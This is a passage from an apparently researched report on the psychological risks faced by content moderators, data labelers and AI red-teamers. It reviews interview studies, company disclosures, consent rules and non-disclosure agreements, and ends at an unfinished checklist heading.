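The way researchers recruit moderators can greatly change the rate of illness they find. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people who take a moderation job become ill. If ill moderators are twice as likely as healthy ones to answer an online survey, the survey will find a rate of 33 percent. Now suppose that half the ill moderators quit within a year, compared with a tenth of the healthy ones. A survey of those still at work would find 10 ill people among 82, or 12 percent. Two careful studies of the same job could therefore report rates that differ almost threefold, when the true rate is 20 percent.

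There are signs that both problems are real. Distress was higher in the open survey than at the company, as volunteer bias would predict. If the people who suffer most leave early, one would not expect distress to grow reliably with years in the job, and neither Spence's open survey nor the older research it reviews shows that it does. Employees may also conceal symptoms. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, nearly a third of moderators had at least some concern about the confidentiality of its wellbeing services, and they might also distrust a survey that reached them through the company.

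None of the studies assessed moderators before they started the job, so they can't show how many would have become ill anyway. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed participants for 18 months, longer than the other studies, but all of them were using a psychological support program. Gauthier and colleagues call for research that follows workers from their first day until after they leave. Such research would also need a comparison group with similar pay and job security, because poverty and insecure work can make people ill even if they see no violent content.

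*A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material* cites a PTSD rate of 13 percent among Canadian lawyers over eight months and reports that a quarter of American investigators of online child abuse had high levels of secondary traumatic stress. These figures from related jobs make it plausible that a substantial minority of moderators are affected, but the comparison is rough. Lawyers and investigators often meet victims or offenders and can sometimes see a case resolved, while a moderator may see many more disturbing items and never learn what happened to anyone in them.

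There is even less evidence about the Nairobi labelers who worked for OpenAI. They read text, whereas most moderators in these studies also saw images or video. None of the studies reports separate results for people who label toxic text to train AI.

### What an employer could honestly disclose

Employers have no basis for quoting a precise risk, but they would also mislead applicants by saying only that the risk is unknown. An employer could tell applicants that some moderators have developed PTSD or depression, and that some were still ill a year after leaving. It could also tell them that in several surveys between a quarter and a half of moderators scored high enough to warrant a professional assessment, and that those who saw distressing material daily reported more symptoms than those who saw it less often. An applicant could use this information even without a precise figure, for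 example to refuse the job or ask for fewer hours on violent material. Because the risk seems to rise with exposure, an employer that later increased the amount of distressing material would need to tell workers and ask for their consent again.

Uncertainty about the risk is also a reason to shift its costs from the worker to the employer. With a fixed bonus, the worker bears the loss if *p* is higher than she thought. If the employer promised to pay for treatment and lost wages whenever the work made someone ill, she would know those costs were covered without having to estimate *p*, although no payment would remove the suffering. Because symptoms can outlast the vendor, as they may for Sama's former workers, the AI company or an insurer would have to guarantee the promise.

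## Interviews and company reports on harm to red-teamers

No published study has measured how often red-teamers develop PTSD, depression or any other lasting disorder. Researchers have interviewed small groups of them and tested 20 people before and after a single session, and AI companies have published a few statements about their testers' wellbeing. Other arguments about the danger compare red-teaming with jobs such as acting or soldiering. This evidence is not enough to calculate *p*, the yearly chance of harm that a worker would need to know to price the job, but it does give reasons to think that red-teaming can hurt people in ways that moderation does not.

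### How playing the attacker might cause harm

Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, describe how red-teamers create the kind of material that moderators only review. A red-teamer takes on the persona of, say, a sex trafficker or a terrorist, invents a plan to use against the system, and then judges how harmful the answer is. She may first have to study real extremists to learn how they behave. One red-teamer suggested a motto for the work: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Sometimes red-teamers instead play an innocent user at risk, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice.

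Gillespie and colleagues, all researchers at Microsoft, warn that this can lead to moral injury, which is lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent what one believes is wrong. A moderator who deletes a racist post may feel guilty that she cannot stop others like it, but she knows she did not write it, whereas a red-teamer who persuades a model to write one has helped produce it. She does so because she wants the company to fix the fault, and for some people that reason may be good enough to prevent any guilt.

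The reason for red-teaming is weaker if the faults it finds are not fixed. Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how many of the problems red-teamers find are fixed. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed a tester in China whose boss hinted on the fifth day that the team should let the company's defenders win to avoid trouble later.

Gillespie and colleagues also mention a "loss of self", which sometimes affects undercover police officers who regularly break rules for a good cause. Red-teamers may also have intrusive memories. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) quotes two red-teamers, Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who wrote in the Boston Globe that they would be "remembering that dead face swinging from the hand fisted in its hair" for far too long. Moderators have such memories too, but red-teamers may also remember that they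 asked for the image.

### Interviews with red-teamers at technology companies

The main source of testimony is *AURA*, by Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024). Between June and August 2023, they surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labeled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. They recruited through technology companies, vendors and personal contacts, and more than three-quarters of the people surveyed were full-time employees.

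One interviewee, whose job was to generate sexual, violent and racist content and then sift through the results, had to "dive into white supremacist blogs", learn how people there used language and bring it back to the team. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the better someone was at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about having made it produce something harmful. Another tester worked from a list of prompts someone else had prepared, and found it reassuring to think, "okay, I didn't come up with this." That remark supports the idea that writing the prompts is part of the problem, since the model's answers could be just as unpleasant either way.

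Other red-teamers were less affected. One did not feel troubled enough to join the support services. Another, who saw disturbing images only occasionally, found a walk or a game of Tetris afterwards enough, but thought that someone doing the work for six and a half hours a day would need more protection. The red-teamers in the survey had a median exposure of 15 hours a week. Half of them spent no more than an hour and a half at a stretch, while the median stretch across the whole survey was three and a half hours. Five of the nine red-teamers had used professional support such as therapy, compared with 72 percent of everyone surveyed. One interviewee said the wellbeing sessions were "not for vendors", so some people who needed help may have been unable to get it at work.

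Later papers have drawn more from these interviews than the data support. Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did any red-teaming, and most of them also labeled data or moderated content. Only one interviewee did red-teaming exclusively. Two survey respondents described guilt and intrusive thoughts outside work, but Zhang and colleagues do not identify them as red-teamers. Across the survey, nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale. Pendse and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that red-teamers suffer nightmares, hypervigilance and symptoms of PTSD.

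Zhang and colleagues also presented their findings to 14 content workers in two workshops. The participants agreed strongly that harmful content caused psychological and physical symptoms. But moral injury was among the three of eleven challenges that they found least accurate. This is weak evidence against moral injury in red-teaming, because only one participant identified as an AI tester, and that person was a volunteer.

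The three papers that have drawn the most attention to the problem are also not independent of one another. Jina Suh, a Microsoft researcher, co-wrote all three, and Gillespie's and Pendse's papers rely on the interviews in *AURA*.

### Testing a model for prejudice against oneself

Companies want red-teamers who can recognize subtle prejudice. The people best able to do so are often its targets, but the work may also hurt them because the material is about people like them. One red-teamer in *AURA* said that a team shouldn't consist only of white men, but added that repeatedly seeing offensive material about one's own group could have a long-term effect.

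*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured the short-term effect of red-teaming in South Korea. The researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans regard as less able than graduates of prestigious universities in the capital. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot insult people like them. One asked it to play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then ridicules the tutor to a friend. The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful.

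Participants reported much more distress afterwards. The average rise was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the changes (*d* = 1.08), which psychologists consider a large effect. Negative feelings rose by nearly as much. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group's standing, although their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. The overall fall in group esteem only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

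Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Some participants found a model's insults harder to dismiss than a person's, because they believed the model had learned what people privately think. One said, "When the AI speaks, it feels like the whole world is speaking to me."

Red-teaming could be painful whether or not the attack succeeded. One woman was hurt by the model's answers but proud that she had completed the attack, and another was angry that she had succeeded so well. Several participants were relieved when the model refused to insult them, but a man whose attempts all failed was ashamed that he had repeatedly tried to make it agree he was inferior. Another participant felt guilty about writing prejudiced prompts and inventing experiences. These accounts complicate the finding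 in *AURA* that skilled red-teamers feel worse, because even an unsuccessful tester has to write the attack.

The study is the best direct evidence that red-teaming can cause distress, but it had no comparison group, and spending 45 minutes writing about discrimination might be upsetting even without a chatbot. Kim and colleagues took their second set of measurements straight after the task, so the study cannot show how long the effects lasted. They offered information about free counseling for a week afterwards, and nobody reported lasting distress. Gillespie and colleagues warn against reading too much into this kind of lack of reports. The organizers of a public red-teaming event in 2023 called it safe because nobody had used the therapists on call, but people may avoid a therapist because of stigma or because they do not realize they need one.

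The conditions were also much better than in most data work. The advertisement warned of offensive content, and the researchers explained the consent form aloud before starting. They excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma on a screening questionnaire. Participants received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours (roughly $15 to $19 an hour) and could stop at any time with full pay. One person ended the task ten minutes early.

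### Who gets the worst material

Some red-teamers are new to the field or hold junior positions. Of the 17 people Ren and colleagues interviewed in China, more than half had been in the field for less than a year. One red team consisted of four part-time interns. In a government project, six junior testers faced a defending team of 17 senior engineers. Most companies offered no formal psychological support, and one tester said that "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Another felt guilty about harming colleagues, who were all trying to stay strong.

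At one company, men originally did most of the testing for AI-generated pornography. Those who were uncomfortable with it left or moved to other work, and one who resigned said it had affected his sex life. Managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they considered more "stable" and less likely to quit. This account comes mainly from one interviewee, and only two of the 17 people interviewed were women. If it is accurate, it shows how economic constraint can determine who is exposed to such material. A manager who gives the worst material to the people least likely to leave will tend to give it to those with the poorest job prospects elsewhere, so low turnover on such a team would be poor evidence that its members are content.

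Permanent employees can also have trouble refusing. Gillespie and colleagues point out that people who red-team for their own employer usually have job security but may not be able to turn down a request. An engineer may have agreed to the job long before anyone asked her to imitate a child abuser.

### How far the comparisons hold

With so little direct evidence, Pendse and colleagues turn to research on other kinds of work. They use the term interactional labor for the cycle of playing a malicious person, anticipating harm, documenting it and starting again. They cite studies of American veterans to show that taking part in harm can be worse than watching it. Veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms, even after researchers adjusted for how much violence they had experienced. Slaughterhouse workers also have higher rates of depression and anxiety, which Pendse and colleagues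 link to killing animals.

These comparisons support the general idea that participation matters, but they are weak evidence of how large the risk to red-teamers is. A red-teamer knows that the conversation is fictional and that its purpose is to prevent harm, while a soldier or slaughterhouse worker knows that a person or an animal has died. Slaughterhouse work can also be dangerous and badly paid, which might explain some of the workers' depression.

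The research on virtual reality comes closer, because nobody is really hurt. In one experiment, which repeated Stanley Milgram's 1963 study of obedience, people gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman when she answered questions wrongly. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she was not real. People who communicated with her only by text also reacted, but less strongly. However, stress during an experiment is not a lasting disorder, and the experiment resembles only some red-teaming. It is more like a test in which the red-teamer asks the model to play a child and then threatens the child than one in which she asks for bomb-making instructions, where the model plays her accomplice rather than her victim.

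*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on the ethics of using robot swarms in emergencies, reports that physical distance does not reliably give drone operators psychological distance. Detailed images can even make them feel closer to the people they watch. This counts against the assumption that red-teaming must be safe because it happens on a screen, although the comparison is limited because the people drone operators watch are real.

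Pendse and colleagues compare each part of the red-teamer's job with a profession that does something similar:

| Profession | What it shares with red-teaming | Where the comparison weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | They play malicious or suffering characters, and some have taken on a character's symptoms or thoughts | They usually perform a part that someone else wrote |
| Therapists | They face an endless series of similar harms and can lose compassion | They meet real clients and can see some recover |
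| Conflict photographers | They have to look closely at violence in order to document it | The violence is real and they may be in danger themselves |
| Content moderators | They review disturbing material repeatedly, often under confidentiality agreements | They do not create the material |

Acting is the most useful comparison for the loss of self. Pendse and colleagues cite actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees and developed similar symptoms in daily life. These cases show that pretending can affect people who know they are pretending, but not how often this happens. A red-teamer might also switch characters every few minutes, which could protect her from identifying with any of them.

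Content moderation is the best guide to how repeated exposure affects red-teamers, since many people do both jobs and see similar material. It is an uncertain guide to the rate of illness. In one survey, 93.1 percent of moderators scored outside the healthy range for distress, but only about a third had moderate to severe distress. Pendse and colleagues overstate the danger by reporting 93.1 percent as the share with moderate to severe distress.

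Pendse and colleagues also borrow ways of coping from each profession. Red-teamers could adopt actors' practice of "de-roling", deliberately reestablishing who they are after playing a part, and managers could vary red-teamers' projects as some organizations vary social workers' caseloads. Success in other professions would not show that these proposals work for red-teamers.

### What the companies have published

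Anthropic's early red-teaming study gives the most favorable picture. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), the company recruited several hundred untrained crowdworkers and, as Gillespie and colleagues recount, told them to "make the AI behave badly". Liane Lovitt reviewed earlier research, interviewed professionals who deal with online abuse and surveyed the crowdworkers about their wellbeing. Pendse and colleagues report that the company used several measures and that the workers felt positive about the task. In another paper that year, Anthropic researchers called red-teaming "rather unsavory work".

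The positive ratings deserve some weight because Anthropic surveyed the workers directly and included far more of them than *AURA* did. But Anthropic also assigned the tasks, so a crowdworker who hoped for more work might have hesitated to complain. Anyone who found the task unbearable could also have left before answering.

The wording of a question can also affect what workers report. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), a study by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, asked people who labeled toxic text how the task affected their wellbeing compared with similar tasks without such language. It repeated the question after roughly every two hours and 45 minutes of work and counted each person's most negative answer. By that measure, 30.2 percent said the effect was "much more" negative and 32.1 percent "a bit more". Although these workers were not red-teamers, their answers show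 that a general question about enjoyment could miss harm, because someone may like a job and still find it more harmful than the alternative.

*OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company works with outside testers. Pendse and colleagues quote the paper on the importance of "mental health resources, fair compensation, and informed consent". In *Red Teaming Network*, OpenAI promises to pay all members of its pool of outside experts when they join a project. This is firmer than the arrangements Gillespie and colleagues describe, in which AI companies reward experts with prestige, job opportunities or free use of their models.

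OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its submission to an international reporting scheme, says that more than 100 outside red-teamers tested GPT-4o before its release. They came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages and had access to versions of the model for several months. These figures do not show how the work affected the testers or how many of them handled disturbing material, since the company also recruits experts in subjects such as chemistry and law.

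Anthropic's more recent policy applies to vendors. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the model's safety tests, says that Anthropic hires people through data work platforms for preference labeling, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also says the company will work only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow the "crowd worker wellness standards" in its procurement contracts. ConductAtlas, a site that records company policies, notes that the card does not disclose those standards, so a red-teamer who reads it cannot tell whether her vendor is breaking them. The contracts may still protect her if the vendor follows them.

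### Why some reports are positive and others negative

| Group | Conditions | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues | Anthropic recruited them for its study and surveyed their wellbeing | Positive feelings about the task |
| Red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues | A median of 15 hours' exposure a week, often alongside other content work | Guilt and moral injury, though some felt little effect |
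| Testers in Ren and colleagues | Often interns or junior staff, mostly without formal support | Exhaustion and mental strain |
| Participants in Kim and colleagues | One 45-minute session with screening, a warning and full pay for stopping | More distress, but also pride and a sense of purpose |

Anthropic's crowdworkers had less job security than most of the people in *AURA* but gave more positive reports, so employment status alone does not explain the pattern. Being able to choose their topics may have helped. An employee who has to imitate white supremacists because her team needs it has less control over her topics. Gillespie and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's study among their sources, list warnings, breaks, opt-outs and letting testers choose topics they can tolerate as possible protections.

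Length of exposure is another plausible explanation. The median red-teamer in *AURA* spent as much time with harmful content each week as 20 of Kim's sessions would take. If the distress from one session fades within an hour, 20 sessions might do no lasting damage, but if it accumulates, a short study would greatly understate the harm. Nobody has followed red-teamers long enough to find out which happens.

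The effect of pay is harder to assess because none of these studies varied it. Paying Kim's participants $38 did not prevent distress, and no payment is likely to stop someone from remembering an image. Better pay could still make it easier to quit if it let workers save enough to live on for a while.

The positive and negative reports may also be less contradictory than they seem. In Kim's study, 14 of the 20 participants said that 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop, although distress had risen sharply across the group. One woman said that the process had definitely hurt her, but that such wounds had to accumulate for AI to become more ethical. A survey limited to either distress or whether the work was worthwhile would have missed part of her view. Her willingness to continue is some evidence of consent, especially since she could have stopped without losing any money.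 The same answer would be harder to interpret if it came from a crowdworker who needed the next task to pay her rent.

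## What workers are told before they agree

How much a labeler learns before she starts can depend on whether she is legally a research subject or a worker. The Common Rule, a set of US regulations, generally requires researchers to tell subjects the purpose of a study, its foreseeable risks and their right to leave without penalty. An institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks the ethics of research, often has to approve the study first. No comparable consent rule covers a person who labels the same material as a job, so what she learns depends mostly on whoever hires her.

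### Subjects and workers

The Common Rule applies to institutions that take federal research money or have agreed to follow it. Under the rule, a living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about her, for example by interacting with her, and then uses or analyzes it. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) argue in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that whether a crowdworker is a human subject depends on whether the information is about her or only comes from her.

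Some crowdworkers are clearly research subjects. In one experiment, workers earned 15 cents for each question they wrote about a passage, and some could earn another 15 cents if the question fooled an AI model. The researchers wanted to know how the two arrangements changed the workers' behavior. In another experiment, each worker wrote seven truths and seven plausible lies, and the researchers studied how deception varied with age and gender.

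A worker who marks the parts of speech in a sentence is different, because the researcher wants to learn about language, not about the worker. Kaushik and colleagues think this worker is closer to a member of the research team. Researchers often label small datasets themselves, and the same task should fall into the same category whoever does it. Since researchers who label data count as staff and not as subjects, crowdworkers who do the same task should too. Giving colleagues information can't be enough to make someone a subject, because almost every scientist does it.

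Review boards disagree about what counts as research on human subjects. Whittier College's board says that interviews about things, products or policies may not count. Loyola University's board counts any project that interacts with people through methods such as surveys or assessments and publishes the data.

The symmetry argument is convincing about the legal category, but it does not show how much protection a worker needs. A researcher who labels violent text for her own project chose the work, knows what is in the dataset and can usually stop without losing income. A crowdworker may have none of these advantages. Kaushik and colleagues accept that people who are not research subjects can still face risks, and would protect them through employment and workplace safety law. But platforms usually treat crowdworkers as independent contractors, whom much of that law does not cover, so a crowdworker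 can fall outside both research-subject protections and employment law.

Researchers can also avoid review by dividing up a project. One team might pay crowdworkers to write questions, analyze only the questions, and publish them with an anonymous code for each worker. A second team could use the codes to study how the workers differ. Perhaps neither team needs approval, because the first did not analyze the workers and the second never dealt with them and cannot identify them. A single team that did both would have needed approval, and the review board would have checked how it treated the workers. Kaushik and colleagues describe published research that followed this pattern. They recommend that the definition of a human subject also cover cases where researchers release information they collected from people, and that boards consider related studies together.

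Red-teaming is a harder case. Kaushik and colleagues cite a project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers wanted to improve the chatbot, which suggests the workers were staff. But the researchers also sorted the workers' messages by type of offensive language, and someone could use the results to infer which workers were most inclined to a particular kind of abuse.

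The workers in *Activating the Annotator* (2026) were more clearly research subjects, because they discussed their own experiences of marginalization as well as labeling potentially hateful posts. The paper describes emotional labor as a burden on workers. An ethics board approved the study, and the researchers told participants about the offensive content, let them withdraw at any time and did not press them on sensitive topics. A company could collect labels for the same posts without taking any of these steps.

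### What published papers report

In *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023) checked how often papers that used crowdworkers mentioned ethics review, consent and pay. They compared papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, with papers from psychology journals and CHI, a conference on how people use computers.

| Papers that used crowdworkers | Ethics review | Consent | Pay |
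|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2018–2022 (128 papers) | 5% | 3% | 10% |
| NeurIPS, 2018–2021 (143 papers) | 10% | 8% | 24% |
| NeurIPS, 2021 only (48 papers) | 19% | 17% | 54% |
| CHI, 2022 (66 papers) | 42% | 41% | 74% |
| Psychology, 2021 (268 papers) | 72% | 72% | 65% |

In 2021, NeurIPS introduced a checklist that directly asked authors for the estimated hourly wage, and the share of papers that reported pay rose from 12 to 54 percent. The checklist also asked about participant risks and ethics approval, "if applicable", but the share that mentioned ethics review rose only from 18 to 19 percent. An author who considers labelers to be workers rather than participants could honestly decide that the question did not apply.

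Machine-learning papers mentioned ethics review less often than psychology papers partly because they did different kinds of research. Ninety-five percent of the psychology papers studied the participants' behavior, while 70 percent of the papers at each machine-learning conference asked people to evaluate something, such as a model's output. Among behavioral studies alone, 45 percent of NeurIPS papers and 47 percent of CHI papers mentioned ethics review, compared with 73 percent of psychology papers. None of the nine behavioral papers at ICLR mentioned it.

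McKee (2023), a researcher at Google DeepMind, found a similar pattern at NeurIPS and AAAI, another large AI conference. Fewer than a quarter of the papers that collected new data from people reported independent ethics review, informed consent or payment.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), the newest and largest audit, found that papers now report more often whether labelers were paid. It used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The model matched a human-checked sample about as well as human readers matched one another. For 62.5 percent of tasks in papers from 2018 to 2021, the paper did not report whether the labelers were paid. That share fell to 36.7 percent in papers from 2022 to 2025, but those papers gave a specific rate for only 31.8 percent of tasks. Papers that used people to judge a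 model's output, as preference labelers do, reported less than papers that built datasets. The audit did not record consent, ethics review or content warnings, so it cannot show whether workers learned more about the risks.

*TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) audited the documentation of 114 datasets that contain human voices. Only a few of the datasets had documentation that covered consent or harmful content. Documentation was better when researchers had collected the data directly from people or through crowdsourcing than when they had copied it from the internet.

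Workers may have been told about a task even if the paper doesn't say so. *MedFabric* (2026), a test of whether AI can detect invented medical claims, did not seek ethics review because its researchers saw no risk to their three annotators. They still explained the task and its purpose to each annotator on a call, asked for consent and paid $50 an hour.

The NeurIPS checklist has since become more specific. The version reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) includes a question about whether researchers disclosed the risks to participants. Authors may answer "not applicable" if they used neither crowdsourcing nor human subjects. *ReasoningShield* (2025), which presents a dataset for detecting unsafe reasoning by AI models, gives that answer to the checklist's question about instructions and pay, on the grounds that its human experts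 took part only as "professional annotators". The answer follows the checklist's wording, but a professional who reads dangerous text may need a warning as much as a crowdworker does. The fair-wage rule in NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* also mentions contract work, so NeurIPS does not limit all its ethical demands to research subjects.

### How task designers decide

Two interview studies led by Alice Qian of Carnegie Mellon University examine these decisions more closely. For *Locating Risk*, Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 task designers, 16 from industry and seven from universities, about tasks they had posted on crowdwork platforms. Most of the tasks involved hate speech or stereotypes, and nine designers had also asked workers to write adversarial prompts.

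The designers first had to guess how much the material would upset people. One assumed that crowdworkers had already seen such material and were "not getting new revelations about how the internet works". Another reviewed the content with a team to decide how much was acceptable. A third considered a warning only if the share of negative material seemed high enough. The designers relied mainly on their own judgment, and few asked workers beforehand.

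The designers' warnings varied just as much. One designer thought an accurate description of the task was enough. Another listed keywords such as "toxicity", and a third mentioned possible "sensitive or controversial material" without naming it. The most explicit designers told workers they would see hate speech or might feel fear and depression. A worker could see the same posts in two designers' tasks but get a clear warning for one and only a vague one for the other.

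Exit terms also differed. One designer let workers decline at the start without penalty. Another told them that quitting halfway would not affect them negatively, but they would lose their pay. A worker who needs the money might reasonably see losing pay as a penalty.

Some designers learned about harm only afterwards. One recalled a worker who said the task had given him PTSD, and others heard from workers who wished they had been warned. But one designer had stopped asking for feedback, expecting workers to exaggerate. Another noted that the platform's feedback form appeared only at the end of a task, so anyone who left because of the content never saw it. A third found a way to show a form when workers tried to leave early.

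Few designers faced consequences for telling workers too little. One worked for a company whose quality assurance department checked every task before release, but another said that "there would be no consequences" at their company for failing to inform workers. All the academics said that review boards had classed their research as exempt from the stricter rules. The exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" covers only procedures that are harmless and unlikely to have a lasting bad effect, which would be hard to say of tasks involving some violent material. But boards can exempt research on other grounds, and the study does not report which grounds they used.

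### Warnings, recruitment and data quality

Task designers had two practical worries about explicit warnings, the first being that people would not sign up. For *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian and colleagues held separate design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three platform representatives, and showed them mock-ups of warnings and filters. One designer predicted that most workers would turn on a filter for sensitive tasks, leaving researchers short of participants. If that prediction is right, many workers now do sensitive tasks only because they have no easy way to avoid them.

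The workers' answers suggest a smaller effect. Some preferred to judge each task separately because a filter might leave them with less work, and some cared more about pay or whether a task looked fun. One thought many colleagues ignored sensitive content because they just wanted to "collect their money". Others would accept fewer tasks to protect their mental health. The sample was small, and all the workers were in the United States, Britain or the European Union, so their answers are weak evidence of how workers in Nairobi would respond.

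The second worry was that a warning would change the answers. A designer who wants a spontaneous reaction to a biased job advertisement may not want to tell workers beforehand that it is biased. One designer in *Locating Risk* preferred to tell workers that the task was about their opinions of a computer system, rather than about concerns over sensitive topics. Another suggested delaying disclosure until a worker's second or third task, so as not to upset beginners, who would then consent to their first task uninformed.

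One designer chose not to limit a task to workers who had agreed to see sensitive content, because they wanted people who were "sensitive to a particular extent". This can be scientifically justified, since people who dislike hate speech may recognize it better. But a designer could still warn such people about the content and pay them to take part.

Other designers thought that warnings improved data. One noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers properly. Others said that honest designers earned a good reputation and attracted more careful workers. Neither study measured accuracy with and without a warning, so these remain impressions. The effect of a warning probably depends on the task. It might distort an experiment on first impressions, but it seems unlikely to stop someone from correctly labeling a description of torture.

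### Whose job is disclosure?

The three groups in *Worker Discretion Advised* wanted different things at each stage.

| Stage | Workers | Task designers | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining a platform | Protection from sensitive tasks | A large and varied pool of workers | Protection from liability |
| Choosing a task | Enough information to decide | Enough people to do it | To keep both workers and designers |
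| Doing the task | Freedom to stop | Complete results | Few abandoned tasks |
| After a poor warning | A response from the designer | A chance to make up for the mistake | Continued trust |

Workers tended to assume that someone had checked the tasks for harm, while designers assumed that workers who might be harmed would avoid them. One worker wanted platforms to punish designers who gave poor warnings, and another wanted platforms to review disclosures in advance. One designer objected to being "scanned or judged" and wanted to describe the research in their own words. Another thought that finding enough workers for sensitive tasks was the platform's problem, because designers were its customers.

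Platforms did not fully accept the responsibility either. The researchers showed participants a sign-up question about whether workers were willing to see sensitive content, with a notice that the platform could not guarantee to shield them from it. A platform representative said such a statement "gives the company or the employer some cover". One worker thought anyone who answered no should never see a task with such content again.

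The groups disagreed about what "sensitive" meant. One designer took it to mean workers' private information, while another thought of Netflix's warnings about nudity, violence and drugs. A worker described an upsetting task that its designer had apparently not considered sensitive. A platform could reduce this confusion by requiring designers to name the material, such as "descriptions of child abuse", instead of ticking a box marked "sensitive".

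The task designer is usually best placed to describe the content, because she has seen it or can look at it. The platform is better placed to require a description, store each worker's preferences and ensure that leaving a task does not damage the worker's record. If they share the job without dividing it this way, each may assume the other has done it.

### Forms that workers sign

In December 2019 Accenture, which ran a moderation site for YouTube in Austin, Texas, sent its moderators a form headed "Acknowledgement". The Verge published parts of it in January 2020. By signing, moderators accepted that the work might affect their mental health and "could even lead to Post Traumatic Stress Disorder (PTSD)". They also promised to make full use of the company's wellness program, to seek more help if they needed it, and to tell a supervisor or a human resources adviser if the work was harming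 them. The Financial Times reported that moderators of Facebook content had received similar forms. Accenture said it regularly updated the information it gave staff so that they understood the work.

The form informs workers by naming a specific illness, which many of the designers in *Locating Risk* did not do. An applicant who read it before taking the job would have good reason to ask questions or look for other work.

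But Accenture also gave the form to people who were already doing the job, four days after The Verge had reported on moderators at the same site who had developed PTSD. By then these workers could use the warning only to decide whether to stay, and some had come to depend on the salary. The published wording omits how often moderators become ill and how much disturbing material they see.

The moderator also makes most of the promises in the form. She promises to look after herself and report problems, but the company does not promise to move her to other work or pay for treatment. If she later became ill and had not told a supervisor, the company could point out that she had broken her promise. The published wording does not ask her to give up any legal claim. In research, the Common Rule forbids consent forms that even appear to make subjects waive their rights. The form informs new applicants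 to some extent, but for existing staff it seems to protect the company more than it helps them choose.

The Verge reported in 2019 that American moderators employed by Cognizant, a vendor for Facebook, had to sign nondisclosure agreements promising not to discuss their work or even acknowledge that Facebook was the client. Some secrecy was reasonable, because moderators see users' private information and an angry user might try to find the person who deleted a post. But moderators said they felt pressure not to discuss the emotional effects of the job, even with people close to them.

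A non-disclosure agreement can undermine the consent of people who have not yet signed it. Nobody can state the risk of content moderation precisely, so an applicant's best source of information may be someone who has done the job. If former moderators think they aren't allowed to talk about it, she has to rely on the recruiter, who wants to fill the position. This is a more serious problem if recruiters hide the nature of the job, as some workers have alleged in court.

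A narrower confidentiality agreement could protect users equally well by banning moderators from identifying users or copying their posts. It could expressly allow moderators to tell anyone about the types of content they see, their hours, their pay and their symptoms. An agreement that also forbids them to discuss these things protects the firm from criticism, partly by keeping applicants uninformed.

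### Consent to the purpose

A preference labeler can choose between two answers without learning which company wants the comparison or what product will use it. In a 2023 investigation for New York magazine and The Verge, Josh Dzieza found that workers on Remotasks received projects under meaningless code names and often did not know who the client was. Many did not know that Scale AI owned the platform.

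A worker's consent can be valid even if she doesn't know what her work will be used for. A factory worker who makes screws does not usually learn what each one will hold together. Purpose matters more if it might lead a reasonable person to refuse or to ask for more money. Someone might happily improve a homework assistant but refuse to help with a weapon or a system for monitoring refugees. The Common Rule similarly requires researchers to give subjects the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part.

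Many labelers would also want to know whether they are training a system to do their own job. In preference labeling this begins immediately, because the reward model learns from their choices and then takes over most of the scoring. A lawyer who grades a model's legal advice may be helping to automate legal work as well as grading.

Workers can be told how their labels will be used. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of how to recover a model's instructions from its internal activity, annotators learned that their labels would help calibrate an AI judge, a model that grades outputs. They belonged to a related research lab and did the labeling in their regular paid hours, so they probably found this less threatening than a freelancer who grades answers for a living would.

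Knowing the purpose of the work may not help a worker protect her job. If one lawyer refuses to grade answers, the vendor can hire another, and the model will improve almost as quickly. She might accept the work even if she would prefer that no lawyer did it. Knowing the purpose still lets her decide whether to take part, and it could help lawyers bargain as a group for higher pay or for limits on how the company uses their answers.

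Companies may have good commercial reasons to hide a client's name, but they can still tell workers how the data will be used. A vendor could tell workers that their choices will train a chatbot to give consumers legal advice, and that software may later do some of the grading. Companies and researchers often find new uses for data after collecting it, so the vendor may be unable to list every future use. It could instead describe the range of permitted uses, name the uses it rules out, and ask for workers' consent again before going beyond those limits.

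### A checklist for valid disclosure

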